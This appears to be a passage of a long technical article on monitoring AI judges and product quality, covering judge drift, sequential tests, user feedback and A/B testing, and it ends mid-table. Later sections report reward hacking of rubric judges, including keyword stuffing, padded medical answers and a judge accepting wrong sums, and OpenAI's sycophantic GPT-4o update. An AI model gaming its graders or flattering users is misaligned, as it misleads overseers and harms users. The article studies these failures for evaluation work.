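A school that switched judges from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 halfway through the year would have seen its students appear to get much worse, with a false decline of 133 points. Recalibrating each version with 100 human-scored essays reduced that decline to almost nothing on average.

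A team can detect changes in the judge with an anchor set, a fixed set of human-labelled responses that the judge rescores regularly. In Sunkavalli's tests, rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect each of the four larger changes at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point change needed about 100 essays. Pass/fail verdicts carry less information than scores out of 1,000, so they need more anchors. If a new version of the judge changes 5% of its verdicts, there is a 36% chance that it changes none of the verdicts on a set of 20 anchors.

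The average can also miss the most serious damage. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three open models score research proposals. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a different, specific explanation for each one, so an engineer who read a few would have noticed nothing wrong. The model could still tell good code reviews from bad ones, which is a reason to take anchors from the company's own product.

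Zhang and Yang propose three checks before a team adopts a new judge, using about 200 calls on anchors:

1. If more than half the scores are identical, or good and bad anchors get nearly the same scores, do not use the new judge.
2. If the new judge ranks the anchors differently, by more than the variation between two runs of one version, keep the old judge or rescore the old responses with the new one.
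3. If only the general level has moved, recalibrate.

The limit on identical scores makes sense only for graded scales, since a pass/fail judge will give most responses from a good product the same verdict. A team can instead compare the sensitivity and specificity of the two versions of a pass/fail judge.

Anchors are better at revealing a change than at measuring its effect on other material. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, scores fell by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors but by 0.73 on a larger pool of proposals. A team still needs human labels on current traffic to correct a live pass rate.

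### Keeping track of versions

Some model names always point to the vendor's latest version, so the judge can change without the company doing anything. Asking for a dated version prevents this, but only while the vendor offers it. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider restricted access to Sonnet 4, and all 12 test requests to it failed.

A company should store the exact version of the judge, the rubric, the prompt and the settings with every score. It should also store the judge's original output and the rule for handling output that a program cannot read. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate before giving a verdict, and measured accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points. But their program counted any first verdict it could not read as a vote for answer A, and they did not save the original text, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

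An evaluator needs a new version number when its rubric is edited, just as it does when its model changes. After MagicSchool recalibrated its evaluators, partly by rewriting their rubrics, the evaluators raised far fewer flags on the same test responses. On a dashboard without version numbers, that drop would look like a large improvement in the product.

When a company changes its judge on purpose, it can run both versions for a while and mark the switch on its charts. If it has kept old responses, it can also rescore some of them with the new judge so that past and current scores are comparable. Rescoring 1,000 responses from each of the past 12 months would cost about $120 at one cent each.

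### Why checking every day produces false alarms

Even when nothing has changed, scores vary by chance. A significance test at the 5% level then gives a false alarm 5% of the time, but only if the shop runs it once, at a time chosen in advance. If the shop tests each day's pass rate against its usual rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

Adding each day's data to a growing total does not solve the problem. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) includes a dashboard from an experiment that compared a web page with an identical copy of itself. At one point, the dashboard displayed more than 95% confidence that one was better, and anyone who stopped the experiment then would have reported a difference that did not exist. Constant checking over 10,000 observations can more than double the rate of false alarms, and without a time limit,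 a false alarm is certain eventually.

People who run A/B tests can wait until a chosen end date to look at the results, but monitoring has no end date. A company that waited a month before looking would not catch problems early enough.

### A test based on betting

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes tests that stay valid however often someone checks the data. An imaginary bettor starts with €1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The odds are fair if the claim is true, so the bettor can expect to make a profit only if it is false.

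Suppose the shop's pass rate is normally 90%, and the bettor suspects that it has fallen to 80%. Each failed response doubles the bettor's money, and each passed one takes away a ninth of it. At a pass rate of 90%, this is a fair game:

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

If the pass rate has fallen to 80%, the money typically grows by about 4.5% per response and reaches €20 after roughly 70 responses, but if nothing has changed, it typically shrinks.

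The shop raises an alarm when the money reaches €20. If more than one bettor in 20 could reach €20 in a fair game and then stop, bettors would finish with more than €1 on average, which is impossible at fair odds. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if the shop checks the money after every response. This is called Ville's inequality.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which nothing had any effect, testing the data after every ten respondents from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests gave far too many false positives, while the test designed for repeated checking kept the false positive rate below 5%.

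The bettor doesn't need to know the size of the fall in advance and can adjust each bet to the results so far. But the normal pass rate has to be right. If it was really 89% all along, the bettor can eventually get rich without any fall, so it is safer to bet only on falls larger than some margin. The 5% risk is also for a single bettor, so a shop that starts again with a new €1 every month takes on another 5% risk each time.

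### Two alarms and a rule for choosing between them

A valid alarm still doesn't show whether the product or the judge has changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, adds a second alarm that only the judge can set off. The system has four parts:

1. A cheap judge scores every response, and a strong judge also scores a random 30% of them. A form of prediction-powered inference uses the strong judge's scores to correct the cheap ones.
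2. For each combination of criterion and topic, a bettor bets that the average score has fallen by more than 0.05 from its normal level, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. After every fifth response, the strong judge rescores one of 200 anchors, which people scored before monitoring began.
4. Other bettors bet that the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores on these anchors has changed in either direction.

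A worse product cannot affect the anchors, because the responses and their human scores stay the same. A changed judge affects both the anchors and the live scores, so it can set off both alarms, and the product alarm may come first. Li's rule therefore waits up to 300 responses after a product alarm before giving a verdict. If the anchor alarm comes first or during that wait, the verdict is "judge". If the wait ends without an anchor alarm, the verdict is "system", Li's term for the product.

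Li tested the rule on chatbot responses and summaries that people had already rated. Each simulated stream contained 1,200 of these, with a change after the first 300. Two real changes to the judge were tested: replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored slightly more leniently, and giving the same model a stricter prompt. To imitate a worse product, Li selected bad responses that the cheap judge had overrated.

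| What changed | Correct verdict | Chatbot responses | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | "Judge" | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Judge's prompt, made stricter | "Judge" | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Product | "System" | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Nothing | No alarm | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

The perfect result for the new model is less impressive than it looks, because the new judge gave higher scores and the product alarm goes off only when scores fall. The rule was therefore unlikely to attribute the change to the product. The result mainly shows that the anchors can detect a small change.

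The stricter prompt is a better test because it made the product look worse. Half of those 120 streams also contained a real decline in the product, so a "judge" verdict does not rule one out. Li still counts "judge" as correct for those streams, because the team cannot trust the scores until it has recalibrated the judge.

The result also depends on having enough anchors. In a test with a simulated judge change, Li used only 50 anchors, rescored one after every 20th response, and waited only 50 responses for the anchor alarm. The rule then wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 streams.

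For comparison, Li ran an ordinary significance test on the same anchor scores, repeating it after each new score. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the chatbot streams in which nothing had changed, while the bettors did so in 3%.

The system cost about 64% as much as using the strong judge on every response. A cheaper version, which used the strong judge and the anchors more sparingly, cost 21% as much but missed most declines in the product. Both figures come from very short streams. Detecting the new model from the anchors typically took 498 responses, or about 100 rescored anchors. At one cent per anchor, a company with a million responses a day could rescore 100 anchors every hour for $24 a day.

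Li is the study's only author, and the streams are partly simulated, so the method still needs a trial on live traffic. Anchors can also become outdated. If the shop extends its return period from 30 to 60 days, the human scores on old answers about returns will be wrong, and people will have to score those answers again. Li combines the anchors from all topics, so the system may also miss a change in the judge that affects only one topic.

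The rule also has no verdict for a change in users' requests. If customers ask harder questions within a topic, scores fall while the anchors stay the same, so the verdict is "system". The team should replay old requests before looking for a fault in the product.

### Why a fall in one group disappears in the average

Suppose 1% of a product's responses are in Burmese, and their pass rate falls from 90% to 60%. If all other responses stay at 90%, the overall rate falls by 0.3 points, to 89.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a single ordinary test, a company would need roughly 160,000 judgments from before the fall and as many from after it. If it looked only at Burmese responses, about 30 from each period would be enough.

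Li found the same effect with a mild fall in the helpfulness of creative writing. A monitor that combined all topics never detected the fall, even when the strong judge scored 30% of responses. Separate monitors for each topic detected it in about 70% of streams at that rate.

More monitors mean more chances of a false alarm, so each one needs stronger evidence. Li's five criteria and six topics require 30 bettors for the chatbot responses, one for each combination. To keep the total risk at 10%, each bettor has to turn €1 into €300, while a single bettor would need only €10. But when money grows at a steady percentage rate, the wait increases much less than the target does. In the shop's example, it rises from about 52 responses to about 128. That is a modest delay for detecting a fall that wouldn't show in the average, though a small group may take a long time to produce 128 responses.

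Besides topic and language, it can be useful to group responses by server type, app version and conversation length, because a fault may affect only one such group, as happened twice at Anthropic.

### Three server faults in 2025

In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude made some of its responses worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them.

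| Fault | Effect | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse responses | From 5 August; fixed on 4 September, with the rollout continuing after that |
| A wrong setting disturbed the choice of words | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 25 August to 2 September |
| New code exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that prepares programs for a chip | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out | Late August to 12 September |

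Users noticed first and began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, so even if every one of those responses had been bad, the overall pass rate would have fallen by less than a percentage point. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic greatly increased the share of requests affected, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Their later messages were likely to go there too, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none.

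Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked responses by hand and released changes to small groups first. It says its evaluations were too noisy, and that they missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause.

Privacy controls then slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can read conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not examine many of the bad responses.

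Afterwards, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. A test on a correctly configured server cannot detect that live requests are going to the wrong one. Anthropic also added a check for unexpected characters, which needs no judge, and promised better tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy.

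### Three product changes in 2026

The next case involved deliberate changes to Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the changes did not affect the underlying models or the service other companies use to reach them.

| Start | Change | End |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to reduce long waits | 7 April |
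| 26 March | Deleted old reasoning from sessions after an hour without activity; a bug made this happen again at every later turn | 10 April |
| 16 April | Told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in its final response | 20 April |

Users again noticed the problems first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that their descriptions varied widely. An AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems.

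Each change reached users for a different reason. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort made results slightly worse but much faster. Anthropic thought users would accept that, but many preferred better results. The tests had measured the loss in quality but could not measure how much it mattered to users.

The deletion bug passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a test that starts a new session for every task would never trigger it. The model kept working but no longer had its reasons for earlier decisions, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

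The word limit had passed several weeks of testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the limit.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's instructions, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. More employees will use the same version as the public, since the version they had been using to test new features could behave differently. Changes that might make the model less capable will go through a longer trial and reach users gradually. A gradual release leaves some users on the old version, so the company can score both versions at the same time with the same judge.

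## What users' ratings and behaviour add

Users noticed both of Claude's declines before Anthropic's evaluations detected them. Users know things that a judge can't learn from a transcript, such as whether the code ran or the advice fixed the router. Some report problems through ratings or complaints. Many more leave implicit signals, such as rephrasing a question, giving up or coming back the next day.

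### Ratings and complaints

Few people press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an AI chat tool in their programming software over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

Users who rate responses are not typical. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) explains that people mostly rate when something delights them or, more often, when something breaks. It mentions a product whose ratings implied a quality of 34% when the corrected figure was 83%. Both figures come from the researchers' own earlier filing, but such a gap is plausible. The table compares two products that each give a million responses.

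| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that satisfy the user | 900,000 | 500,000 |
| Satisfied users who rate | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Dissatisfied users who rate | 5% | 1% |
| Thumbs up | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Thumbs down | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Both products get 47% positive ratings, so no calculation based on the ratings alone can tell them apart. Morandi and Viswanathan add assumptions about how readily satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. They also group responses by topic and weight each topic by its share of traffic. In a test with simulated ratings, where GPT-4's scores stood in for true quality, the raw average was off by 25 to 43 points and the corrected average by 4 to 13. With only weak assumptions, the error was still 22 to 33 points, so the result depends heavily on assumptions that a company may get wrong. A company that wants to know the true level should have people score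 a random sample.

Ratings are more useful for finding bad responses and noticing changes. If thumbs-down ratings for one feature double overnight, someone should investigate, even if the usual number is hard to interpret. But a redesign that makes the button easier to find could also cause the increase.

Complaints are usually rarer than ratings, but they can describe what went wrong, provided that the user noticed it.

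### What users write next

A user's next message can contain a reaction to the last response. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the sentiment of these messages and found positive or negative reactions in about 8% of turns, 13 times the number of turns that had ratings. About seven in eight of these reactions were negative. The model matched the researchers' labels 75% of the time. At first it often mistook pasted error messages for frustration, so the researchers added a step to remove the error messages.

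In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched 148,715 public conversations with ChatGPT for 18 signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, adapted from SPUR. GPT-4 found satisfaction in 5,447 conversations (3.7%) and dissatisfaction in 13,582 (9.1%). At least 87% of the conversations showed neither, so the ratio of dissatisfaction to satisfaction can't be assumed to hold for all users. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators more on satisfaction (a kappa of 0.69) than on dissatisfaction (0.50).

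Reading by hand gives a very different count. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 conversations from the same collection, WildChat, and found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of them. They counted every rephrased request and request for clarification, which partly explains the difference. Automatic detection also missed most of the feedback in their hand-labelled conversations. GPT-4o mini found only 36% of it, and 61% of what it flagged was correct. A company can therefore compare rates of dissatisfaction over time only if it keeps the same detector and definitions.

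A message can also be ambiguous. A user may rephrase a request because the answer was bad, because the original request was vague, or because they want something new. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. Praise can also mislead. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that users often praised a model for answering when it should have refused.

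Liu, Zhang and Choi also tested whether complaints help a model write better answers. GPT-4o mini answered requests that had received negative feedback, once with the user's complaint and once without it. A reward model, which predicts what people prefer, chose the answer written with the complaint only 48% of the time when given the complaint, and 19% when not. Training on such answers improved performance on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. The researchers concluded that feedback contains a good deal of information about users but is a noisy signal for improving models.

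Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the automatic judges are partly at fault. They put four kinds of error into each of 500 good answers. In one example, a command meant to delete inactive accounts lost its condition and would delete every account. They also collected 1,000 real cases of negative feedback and had two models try to improve the answers with and without it. The last column covers only cases where the model fixed the problem with feedback and failed without it, so a good judge should always prefer the answer written with feedback.

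| Problem and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge prefers the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial error, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Artificial error, Qwen3 8B | 43% | 78% | 81% |
| Real feedback, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real feedback, Qwen3 8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not given the feedback, and a tie counted as an error. The results for artificial errors are more reliable, because a model decided whether each problem had been fixed, and its verdicts agreed well with people's on the artificial errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on the real cases (0.24). Still, a judge that scores responses afterwards should probably be given the user's next message. Shi and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4 was better at picking the answer a user wanted when given a checklist of that user's stated preferences.

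### Leaving, copying and coming back

The length of a conversation can always be measured. In Nam and colleagues' study of developers, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive and four for neutral ones. A long conversation may therefore be a sign of trouble. But a short one may mean either that the first answer solved the problem or that the user gave up, and a third of the conversations had only one user message, which leaves no reaction to analyse. To tell a solved problem from an abandoned one, a company needs other evidence, such as whether the user asked the same question again an hour later or phoned the support line.

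A reply doesn't always mean that the user is enjoying the conversation. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), Pang, Roller and colleagues used millions of messages from BlenderBot, an early chatbot, to predict which of several possible responses would get a reply. When they always chose the response most likely to get one, the share of controversial responses rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. People did not prefer the new responses. When the researchers instead chose responses likely to get a joyful reply, the two shares fell to 8.5% and 6%.

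When a user copies or accepts an output, it was at least worth trying. This signal is common in tools that complete code as a programmer types, because the programmer has to accept or ignore each suggestion. Nam and colleagues point out that it doesn't carry over to chat, where users may read an answer without accepting anything. A user may also copy code that later fails, or copy a wrong answer to show a colleague. Whether the user has kept the text a day later is more informative, if the product can track that.

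A company can record return visits for every identifiable user, but people return or leave for many reasons. The developers' average sentiment over four weeks correlated at only 0.15 with whether they used the tool in the next four weeks, so it explained about 2% of the variation. Whether a return is a good sign also depends on the product. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained at Meta to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours, which the paper treats as a good sign. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of a support chatbot, where a customer who makes contact again within seven days counts as a failure.

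### What an A/B test can show

If satisfied users return more often, the product may have made them loyal, or loyal users may be easier to please. An A/B test avoids this problem by randomly assigning users to different versions of the product, so any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from the version they used.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a five-week test on tens of millions of members of a streaming service. Some members saw explanations of why the service recommended a title, and others saw none. A judge had approved the output of the system that wrote the explanations. The explanations increased viewing of unfamiliar titles by 0.2% and sessions in which members found something to play by 0.3%. The researchers call good judge scores necessary but not sufficient for such benefits. Because the test compared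 explanations with no explanations, it does not show whether better scores bring larger benefits.

Detecting effects this small requires very large groups. If half of all sessions normally end with a play, a company would need about 1.7 million independent sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3% relative increase. Tests also expose users to versions that may be worse, and they take time. At Meta, results take seven days, and each test can include only a few of the versions teams want to try.

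The result also depends on what the company measures. Nubank, a bank with over 100 million customers, tracks satisfaction (the share of surveyed customers who would recommend the service minus the share who would not) and the self-service rate (the share of customers who finish without asking for a person). In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) used judges and simulated customers to choose a new model for one of Nubank's chatbots. In an A/B test, the self-service rate rose by 8.8 points but satisfaction did not change significantly. Satisfaction can also rise without an increase in self-service. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) warn that a chatbot can get better satisfaction scores by passing difficult cases and frustrated customers to human staff.

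### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A model update can also do well on every measure in an A/B test and still be a bad release. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

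Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good. In small A/B tests, which tracked ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

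The figures were good, but the testers were uneasy. OpenAI launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

In its early assessment, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of these changes used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

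The A/B tests failed because people can like responses that harm them. More ratings, or a larger test with the same measures, would only have confirmed that users liked the update. To detect the harm, OpenAI needed a measure that did not depend on users' approval at the time, such as what happened to them later or a standard set by experts. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should help with flattery that people tire of, but some people may stay satisfied with a chatbot that always agrees with them.

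The offline evaluations missed the sycophancy because they had no criterion for it. Adding one could have revealed the problem even if every user loved the new version. But a company still needs people to use the model and notice problems that nobody has thought to test for.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

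### Tying judge scores to what users do later

A company that uses judge scores to choose between versions needs to know whether changes that raise the scores also improve results for users. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, points out that a judge's agreement with human labels does not show this. The judge may recognise concise answers perfectly even if users don't care about conciseness. The evidence has to come from past product changes for which the company has both the gain in judge score and an A/B test result.

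Both numbers contain noise, which makes the relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's worked example, the true effects on the judge score explain 60% of the variation in the true effects on users. But only 80% of the variation in measured judge gains is real, and only 50% of the variation in A/B results, so the company would observe

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

or 24%. It can correct for this because it knows roughly how noisy each measurement is.

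The company can then decide which changes need an A/B test. In the example, if the judge score rises by at least 2.94 points, the risk that users are no better off is at most 10%, and the company can release the change without a test. If the score falls by more than 3.02 points, the company can drop the change. Only 20% of changes meet either threshold, and the rest still need a test.

In real data, the relationship between a model's ratings and users' behaviour can be close to zero. Schultzberg had GPT-4o mini rate how clearly headlines from 183 old A/B tests told readers what they would get. The ratings explained about 2% of the variation in clicks. A headline's rating would have had to rise by 134 points, more than the 100-point scale allows, to justify releasing it without a test. The weak relationship is not very surprising, since a headline that tells readers what they will get leaves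 them less reason to click.

Nubank's results look much better. Gupta and colleagues compared 11 versions of a chatbot that helps customers whose bank card has not arrived. The versions with fewer failures according to the judges also had higher customer satisfaction. The best two cut the failure rate by 20 to 25 points and raised satisfaction by about 37. However, 11 versions is a small sample, and the later ones had new tools, such as the ability to order a replacement card. A change that large can improve both measures without showing that the judges can predict the effect of a small change in wording. Schultzberg uses two invented groups of changes to show how combining different kinds of change can mislead. The judge score predicts nothing within either group, but it appears to explain 81% of the variation when the groups are combined.

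Meta has tested its predictions on a larger scale. Li, Nath and colleagues scored new versions' responses with their return-visit classifier, then adjusted the scores with a formula based on past A/B tests. They fixed the formula before running the eight tests in the table. These tests compared 113 pairs of versions, and users' engagement clearly differed in 68.

| | Classifier score alone | Adjusted score |
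|---|---|---|
| Predicted a clear rise or fall | 72 | 75 |
| Correct | 24 | 58 |
| Wrong direction | 31 | 0 |
| No clear effect in the A/B test | 17 | 17 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from pairs in which one model was in a more capable class than the other. The formula accounts for class, while the classifier alone got the direction wrong in 31 of 35 such pairs. For models of the same class, the adjusted score was right 25 times and the classifier 23 times. Five other evaluators in use at Meta, including some model judges, predicted engagement less well on a separate set of tests. They may still measure something worthwhile, because the BlenderBot experiment showed that engagement is not the same as benefit.

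A company without a long record of A/B tests can start with individual responses. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose the following method:

1. Collect the real outcome for a small sample of responses from the current version.
2. Fit a curve that predicts the outcome from the judge's score and never falls as the score rises.
3. Use the curve to predict the average outcome for a new version.
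4. Collect outcomes for a small sample from the new version and check that the average prediction error is zero, apart from chance.
5. If it isn't, fit a new curve or make no claim about the new version's level.

The shoe shop could count a response as successful if the customer doesn't have to ask again within a week. Suppose 90% of the responses that the judge passes succeed, and 60% of those it fails. If the new version raises the judge's pass rate from 80% to 90%, the predicted success rate rises from 84% to 87%. The shop then gives the new version to 400 customers, and only 80% of its responses succeed. The margin of error is about 4 points, so the 7-point gap is probably real, which would mean that a pass from the judge no longer predicts success as well as it did.

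Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 requests and five versions of a chatbot. With outcomes for 5% of the responses, it put 99% of the pairs of versions in the right order, at a fourteenth of the cost of collecting every outcome. But four of the ten possible pairs include a deliberately unhelpful version, which should be easy to rank last. The method did detect that the curve did not fit this version. More importantly, the outcome was a rating by GPT-5, so the test shows that a cheap judge can predict an expensive judge's ratings, but not whether it can predict what users do. When the outcome is user behaviour, the fourth step also requires giving the new version to some users.

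The check also has to continue, because a company that releases changes based on judge scores alone no longer learns how those changes affect users. The relationship between the scores and the effects on users can then break down without the company noticing. Schultzberg recommends running A/B tests on a random share of the changes that would otherwise have skipped them.

### When the evidence disagrees

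If judge scores rise but users' ratings and behaviour do not improve, the judge may be overrating the new version, so people should first score a sample of responses from both versions. If they confirm the improvement, the company should then ask whether users could have noticed it. A medical chatbot that stops inventing doses may get no more thumbs up than before, but the company should keep the change anyway. If the chatbot only became more polite, users' reactions are a better guide to whether the change was worth the effort.

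The same distinction applies when users are happier but the judge's scores are worse. When Nubank replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, its chatbot failed the check for conciseness more often, but the customer measures improved. The bank could reasonably conclude that its customers did not mind longer answers. A sycophancy check on GPT-4o might have produced the same pattern, but that check would have deserved more weight, because people are less able to judge whether a chatbot is encouraging them in a bad decision than whether an answer is too long.

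One user measure can also improve while another doesn't, as when Nubank's self-service rate rose and satisfaction stayed the same. The bank needed fewer staff to answer questions, which is a good reason to keep the new model, but it had no evidence that customers were happier.

Expert testers' evidence looks weakest, because there are few of them and they may only be able to say that something feels wrong. A company cannot weigh that directly against an A/B test with thousands of users, but it can ask the testers for examples, turn these into a criterion and score the old and new versions on it before deciding. For example, OpenAI could have counted how often each version of GPT-4o endorsed a plainly bad plan.

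## What happens when the score becomes the target

A team that trusts its judge will soon use the scores to choose between prompts, models and sets of training data. Keeping the highest scorer favors candidates whose responses are better, but it also favors candidates that the judge overrates.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose the shoe shop writes 20 prompts for its chatbot, and the judge scores 1,000 responses from each. The prompts' true pass rates vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Luck adds an error of about one point, which is typical for 1,000 responses at a pass rate of 90%. The judge's bias adds another point, because it rates the style of some prompts more highly than customers do. If all three are independent and normally distributed, the winner will on average lead a typical prompt by the following number of points.

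| Prompts compared | Lead in the test | Lead on new responses, same judge | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

Only a third of the measured lead is real. Scoring the winner again on new requests removes the luck but leaves the judge's taste, so the lead still looks twice as large as it is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule:

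expected true lead = measured lead × variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of the errors)

Automatic prompt optimisation can find what a judge scores highly without anyone retraining a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that detected that the judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, then rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of them.

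### Quality can rise and then fall

Under this rule, comparing more candidates always helps a little. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that in practice it can eventually do harm. They studied reward models, which predict what people prefer. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised responses for the smaller models' scores.

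They did this in two ways. One was to generate n responses and keep the best. The other was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it produces higher-scoring responses. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. For the best of n, the change in gold score followed

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the selected responses have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 only doubles d, so choosing among finished responses is fairly mild optimisation. Reinforcement learning can go much further. Larger reward models, and those with more training data, reached higher gold scores.

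### Models trained against a rubric

Companies now also use reinforcement learning in which a judge scores responses against a rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained models this way on medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). One judge supplied the reward, and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses only to check the results.

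When GPT-4o mini was the training judge, the scores it gave rose sharply while the panel's levelled off. Of the medical criteria that GPT-4o mini had begun to mark as met, the whole panel rejected 39% at the start and 65% by the end. Yet GPT-4o mini had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria when grading the model before training. Agreement on ordinary responses is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will grade responses optimised to score well with it. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed at 15–21%.

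Even a strong judge could not make up for an incomplete rubric. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of prompts, but similar judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, so adding material usually raised the score.

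*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces part of the problem to adding up points. A correct decision about emergency care can earn as many points as a reminder to drink water, which is far easier to produce. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case. Shortening its answers by 42% did not help. A more effective change was to group the criteria, give credit only when a response met the whole group, and withhold that credit for specified serious faults, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still below the untrained model's 54.1.

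Answers to maths problems can be marked right or wrong without relying on opinion. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths problems, using judges that did not see the correct answers. One judge with 7 billion parameters accepted a fluent solution that ended "5 + 8 + 28 = 31", although the correct sum is 41. The table compares these results with the medical ones.

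| Training | Score of the kind used in training | Independent measure |
|---|---|---|
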